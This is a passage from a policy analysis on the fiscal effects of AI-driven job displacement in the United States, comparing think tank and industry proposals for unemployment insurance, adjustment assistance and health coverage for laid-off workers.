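AI improves the budget in every scenario, but that doesn't show that better protection is affordable. Debt still rises well above its present level, and much of the improvement comes from letting programs shrink relative to the economy, which Congress has rarely allowed for long. In the scenario with 2 percent fewer workers, the estimate also leaves out extra spending on public benefits for people without jobs.

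The scenario with 6 percent fewer workers has twice the extra growth but no greater improvement in the debt, because all the new income goes to capital, which the government taxes more lightly than wages. If workers in the richest fifth shared in that income, debt would be 94 points lower. This is a serious problem for funding health insurance through a payroll tax. The tax would fix the unfairness of flat premiums while most people have jobs, but its revenue would lag furthest behind the economy when the most people needed the coverage. A tax on consumption or capital would hold up better, though higher taxes on capital would discourage some investment and drive some abroad.

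Since nobody knows which scenario is closest, Dynan and colleagues look for steps that would help in several. They suggest starting a modernized form of trade adjustment assistance on a small scale, along with modest public purchases of shares, and expanding both if necessary. Congress could also write triggers into law that start help automatically when unemployment stays above a set level. They didn't estimate what this would cost if the worst never happened, but think it might not be much. Guaranteed health coverage after a layoff isn't among their examples, but it also seems useful in several scenarios. It would help a family whatever caused the layoff, and few people would use it if few lost their jobs.

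### A program for AI, or for everyone

The think tanks broadly agree on better unemployment benefits but disagree about whether workers who lose jobs to AI need a separate program. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published in October 2026, calls for larger and longer benefits with common rules on who qualifies. It warns that a program only for AI job losses would struggle to define who is eligible and would depend on Congress to renew it. The institute gets part of its funding from unions, which gain bargaining power when workers can afford to turn down a job, but the warning is sound. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, had existed for 60 years when its authorization lapsed in 2022.

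It is also unclear who would decide whether AI had caused a layoff. A program that relied on employers' statements would have admitted about 30 times as many people in May 2026 as in October, and employers would soon learn which explanation got their former staff more money. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* points out that unemployment insurance already exists in all 50 states and can be paid without establishing why someone lost a job.

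Equitable Growth, a research group concerned with inequality, is less confident in the existing system, noting in an earlier analysis that unemployment insurance was never meant for large, prolonged disruptions or for retraining. Its *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the size of the shock does not justify waiting. Third Way, a center-left group whose trustees come largely from business and finance, would combine its proposed wage insurance for older workers with a national minimum benefit and automatic triggers.

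Brookings, which takes donations from foundations and companies, including technology firms, has no single position. Its June framework groups policies into "brakes" on automation, "steers" for employers' choices, "buffers" such as the safety net, and "shifts" in larger arrangements. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* recommends targeted measures over sweeping ones. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that labor unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to rebuild the unions.

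Anthropic has the most direct interest because it sells AI that could do these workers' jobs. In October 2025 it published a list of ideas from economists without endorsing them. They included training grants for mild disruption and, for worse disruption, adjustment assistance for displaced workers, taxes on AI use and a national investment fund. The list also included faster permits for AI infrastructure, which would benefit the company, while a tax on AI use would cost it money. Its chief executive, Amodei, has argued that billionaires should support well-designed progressive taxes, because otherwise they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". Companies like Anthropic also gain if a stronger safety net makes the public more willing to accept automation, though that is no reason to reject the ideas.

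Some economists doubt that these proposals are urgent. They expect ordinary hiring to absorb most people who lose their jobs, as it did after earlier waves of technology, and think Congress can wait to see who needs help. Even Edwards, who supports a new program, accepts that most unemployed workers find a job quickly.

Quick rehiring is a good argument against a large permanent program, but a weaker one against insuring people between jobs. Covering someone for ten weeks until their next job costs little, and they could still have a heart attack in that time. Rehiring has also been slower for people from AI-exposed jobs. Waiting to act has a drawback too. Dynan and colleagues note that much of the policy discussion about factory jobs lost to Chinese imports in the 2000s began only after the damage had become entrenched.
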